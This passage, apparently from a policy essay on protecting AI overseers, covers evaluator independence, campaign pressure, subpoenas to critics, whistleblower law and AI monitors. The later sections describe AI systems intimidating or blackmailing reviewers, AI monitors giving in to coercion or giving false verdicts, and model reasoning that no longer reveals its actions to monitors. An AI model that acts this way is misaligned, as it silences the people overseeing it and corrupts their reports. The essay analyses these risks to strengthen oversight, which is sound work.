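Unclear rules add to the problem because they can discourage permitted conversations as well as forbidden ones, as Schauer argued about vague laws. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation during the investigation itself, and they ask the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

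Anonymous channels would not have helped much here. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" when current and former employees of AI companies called for better whistleblower protection that year. A hotline can protect someone who sends in a single report, but a technical contact for outside investigators has to work under his own name.

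### Evaluators and government institutes

An AI company can't dismiss METR's staff, but it can refuse or reduce their access, or replace the employees who answer their questions. Korbak and colleagues fear that OpenAI will use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or narrowing what outside auditors may see. They ask OpenAI to honour the public promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Such a promise is useful, but the company can withdraw it.

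Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had told the White House they would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. These commitments are voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor has much the same influence as a chief executive who appoints every member of an approval panel. Companies would find it harder to punish an auditor for an unwelcome finding if auditors had fixed terms and had to report to the government when a company ended their contract early.

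Government institutes are less exposed to this commercial pressure because taxpayers pay their staff. The UK's AI Security Institute can publish results that embarrass a developer without losing a client. But it is a research body rather than a regulator, and it has relied on companies to let it test models before release. It also depends on ministers. In June 2025, the US Department of Commerce renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its remit toward American competitiveness. An administrative decision can redirect an institution that would have resisted intimidation, as happened with Palermo's anti-mafia pool.

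### Legislators and campaign money

Regulators can do more than evaluators. The European Commission's AI Office, for example, can demand information from the developers of general-purpose models, and the Commission can fine them. But legislators give regulators these powers, so anyone who wants weaker oversight has a reason to pressure legislators first.

In August 2025, investors and executives in the AI industry launched Leading the Future, an American political committee with more than $100 million in funding commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. That November, the committee chose its first target, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The committee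 argued that state laws like this one would slow American innovation and that the country needed a single national framework.

Campaign spending of this kind is legal and an ordinary way to disagree with a politician, but it can still deter other legislators. The New York legislature had passed the RAISE Act five months before the committee singled out its sponsor, Bores, and the governor signed an amended version in December. Opposing Bores could not undo that vote, but it showed legislators in other states that they might face the same opposition if they sponsored a similar bill.

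If the committee has $100 million and spends $5 million on each race, it can oppose 20 legislators. If only 20 legislators sponsor such bills, each can expect a well-funded opponent, but if 100 do, the risk falls to one in five. Legislators are therefore safer if they act together, and the first few sponsors take the largest risk.

Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Such support makes it less risky for a legislator to defy Leading the Future. But it also makes her depend on one AI company for protection against the backers of another, which could make her reluctant to criticise Anthropic.

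### Subpoenas to nonprofit critics

In October 2025, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of a small nonprofit called Encode, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI for his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode had campaigned for SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, which the governor had signed less than two weeks before Calvin's post. NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it.

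Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the subpoena was part of the company's lawsuit with Elon Musk. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block OpenAI's restructuring, and OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Kwon added that deputies often deliver subpoenas. Encode denied that Musk funded it.

An organisation that has joined a court case can reasonably be asked about its ties to one of the parties, but it is harder to see why that required Calvin's messages to legislators about a different matter. Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's work on mission alignment, wrote on X that the subpoenas didn't seem great, and that saying so was possibly a risk to his whole career. He spoke even though he evidently thought q was well above zero.

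The protections from the previous section work poorly in this case. California's law against SLAPPs didn't help, because OpenAI had not sued the nonprofits. A recipient can ask a judge to narrow a subpoena, but that takes time and a lawyer. Insurance might have paid for the lawyer, but Tyler Johnston, whose watchdog group the Midas Project also received a subpoena, said the subpoena had made his group hard to insure. If insurers refuse the critics who are most likely to face legal demands, another source has to cover their legal costs, such as a fund that several foundations pay into before any dispute begins.

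### Monitoring of activists

In September 2026, the reporter Daniel Boguslaw wrote in The American Prospect that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose the rapid development of AI. He relied on job postings and a podcast interview with two of the company's security managers. One of them described an executive's trip to a city where activists had planned a protest. Samdesk, a risk-detection company, gave about an hour's warning that the protest would start early, so Anthropic's staff took the executive to a service entrance.

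A job posting listed activism alongside terrorism and crime among the threats a new employee would investigate. A manager said Anthropic aimed to move towards "predictive and preventative" work, which Boguslaw calls a "pre-crime" approach.

Anthropic did not answer his request for comment. In July, it had told the Wall Street Journal that it tracks concerning behaviour through a "person-of-interest process" so that it can notice escalation early. In one case, it reported a man to the San Francisco police after he told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had the chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". The man later said he had been joking. *Yapay Zekâ Devinden Tartışma Yaratan Hamle* (Ulaş, 2026), an article on a Turkish culture site, reports that Anthropic rejects the allegations about monitoring activists.

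The evidence shows only that Anthropic follows protests that might affect its executives and keeps records of people it considers threatening, which is less than the article's language suggests. Boguslaw describes no peaceful protester who suffered for protesting. AI executives are also overseers, since they can delay or withdraw a system, and they need protection from violence as much as anyone. But a peaceful activist can't know whether she is in the company's records, and the job posting gives her some reason to think that activism alone could put her there. Even if she hasn't read the posting, the headline of Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026) could raise her estimate of q. Anthropic could lower that estimate by publishing what gets someone into its records, how long it keeps them and how a person can challenge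 them.

In a threat report, Anthropic disclosed that people linked to governments in Mali, China and Iran had used its Claude models to streamline surveillance, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). In Mali, a single consultant working for the security authorities used Claude to build a system that collects mobile data. Such work once required a team, and any member could have refused or told a journalist.

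### Volunteer reviewers

Volunteer code reviewers have the least formal protection of any group in the table, but they have one advantage. Most projects keep new code out until a maintainer approves it, so an AI system that wants to add code has to compel a reviewer to act. Once harmful code is in a project, though, the system benefits if nobody looks at it again, and a tired or nervous volunteer has no duty to look. Companies that rely on a project could give its maintainers access to company lawyers and security staff at little cost and without hiring the maintainers.

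### Whistleblower law in December 2026

Three sets of rules matter most to people who report dangers in AI. The American bill is still only a proposal.

| Rules | Who is protected | Whom they can tell | What they can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of a frontier developer whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues able to investigate | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act |
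| EU Whistleblower Directive, as extended to the AI Act | Employees, contractors, job applicants, former staff and people who help them | Their employer, the authorities, in some cases the public | Breaches of the AI Act |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed, US) | Current and former employees and contractors | Managers, federal regulators, Congress | Violations of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger |

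SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest of them must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to directors. These requirements should raise p as well as lower q. In court, an employee has to show that her report contributed to the retaliation. The developer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

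The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The listed causes include a model evading its developer's control or committing what would be extortion if a human did it. Blackmail of one reviewer would fall far short of the threshold by itself, so she would have to argue that it revealed a larger danger. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The act does not cover contractors, outside evaluators, or engineers who notice something outside their own jobs, although California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report illegal conduct.

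SB 53 would also be unlikely to help Korbak if OpenAI dismissed him for what he told METR. His job probably made him a covered employee, but METR is not on the law's list of who can receive a protected report from such an employee.

The EU's rules are broader. They protect contractors and former staff, and a whistleblower only needs reasonable grounds to believe her information is true. Since November 2025, people with a professional connection to a model developer have also been able to report to the AI Office through an encrypted channel. They can stay anonymous while answering follow-up questions and learning what happened to their report. Protection from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act began to apply only in August 2026. An American employee in San Francisco can use the channel, but European law would probably not stop her employer from dismissing her.

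The proposed American law, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would fill several of these gaps. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and people who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and twice their lost pay. Employers could not use contracts to make staff give up these rights. Like SB 53, however, the law would not protect someone who told only an outside evaluator or a journalist.

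### Retaliation without a human author

All these rules are written for cases where someone retaliates. Suppose an evaluator reports an AI system, and a week later her private messages appear online or her employer receives anonymous complaints about her. Whether the law helps her depends mostly on how people respond.

If her employer dismisses her because of the complaints, she at least has someone to sue. But the manager who made the decision may have believed the complaints and known nothing about her report. In a similar case about an army reservist, *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable when a hostile human supervisor sets up a dismissal that someone else carries out. She would first have to show that an AI system was behind the complaints, and a court would then have to decide whether to treat the system like that supervisor.

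Whistleblower law does much less for a whistleblower if the harm reaches her directly rather than through her employer. SB 53 and the proposed American act restrict what employers do, so neither covers messages published by an unknown agent. The EU directive lists damage to a person's reputation on social media as a form of forbidden retaliation. Once she shows that she reported a breach and suffered harm, the directive presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the person who caused it has to justify it. This rule is strong against an employer, but it doesn't help her if nobody can find the person who caused the harm.

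A separate California law, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The evaluator still has to find the developer or operator and prove the rest of her case. The matplotlib agent's operator was anonymous, so anyone suing would first have had to identify them.

The promised auditors are the least protected. The companies' commitments concern their own controls, and an auditor who faces a campaign of anonymous accusations has no special protection.

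Help that doesn't depend on finding a culprit would avoid these problems. The EU directive already allows member states to offer whistleblowers financial and psychological support. An employer could go further and promise anyone who reports an AI system that for the next year they will face no action because of an anonymous complaint, and that the employer will pay for legal and security help if they need it.

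In the earlier example, one in ten people has such trouble in an ordinary year, compared with three in ten of those who report on a certain system. Out of 100 people who reported, 30 would get help, and ten of them would have had the trouble anyway. Helping those ten is a modest waste compared with helping nobody until an investigator can identify who caused the trouble. Some people might make a baseless report just to gain a year's protection, so the promise should cover only complaints that come with evidence.

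### AI monitors

A company can also give some of the oversight work to software, which has no career, family or private messages that an AI could use to intimidate it. In the Anthropic comparison described earlier, an automated classifier stopped far more of the dangerous commands than human testers did.

An AI monitor can respond to a threat in a message even if it feels no fear and has nothing to lose. In the tests by Smith and colleagues, coercion changed some AI reviewers' decisions. Models can also misreport for reasons of their own, as Claude Mythos Preview did when it gave false verdicts on another AI's refusals.

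A monitor helps much more if it replaces the person who is frightened. In the earlier chain of four acts, one frightened person cut the chance of intervention from 66 to 22 per cent. Suppose a monitor takes over noticing and reporting, and does each 99 per cent of the time. If the frightened person was the one who reported, the chance of intervention rises to 79 per cent. If it was the manager who decides what to do, the chance rises only to 26 per cent, because the monitor's reports still go to someone who is afraid to act on them.

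A company could let the monitor stop a system without asking anyone. This works well when the monitor blocks single commands, because a mistake wastes only a few minutes. But suppose agents take 100,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful, and the monitor catches nine of those but also wrongly flags one in 200 harmless actions. It would raise about 500 false alarms a day. If each one halted an important service, the company would soon weaken the monitor or let a person overrule it.

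A misaligned AI would then have reason to intimidate that person and anyone who sets the monitor's limits or can switch it off. There are probably fewer of these people than there were reviewers, which could make the company easier to silence. The company could reduce this risk by requiring two people from different organisations to approve any weakening of the monitor, and by sending the monitor's most serious alarms to an outside body and to managers at the same time.

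Many monitors also depend on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Korbak and colleagues warn that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor, and they urge companies not to make monitoring harder still while safety relies on it. Korbak had worked at OpenAI on finding out why the written reasoning of Astra, its newest generation of models, had become less useful for monitoring. If a model's written reasoning stops revealing what the model is doing, a monitor may go on approving its actions as before, so people have to test for this and be willing to report it.
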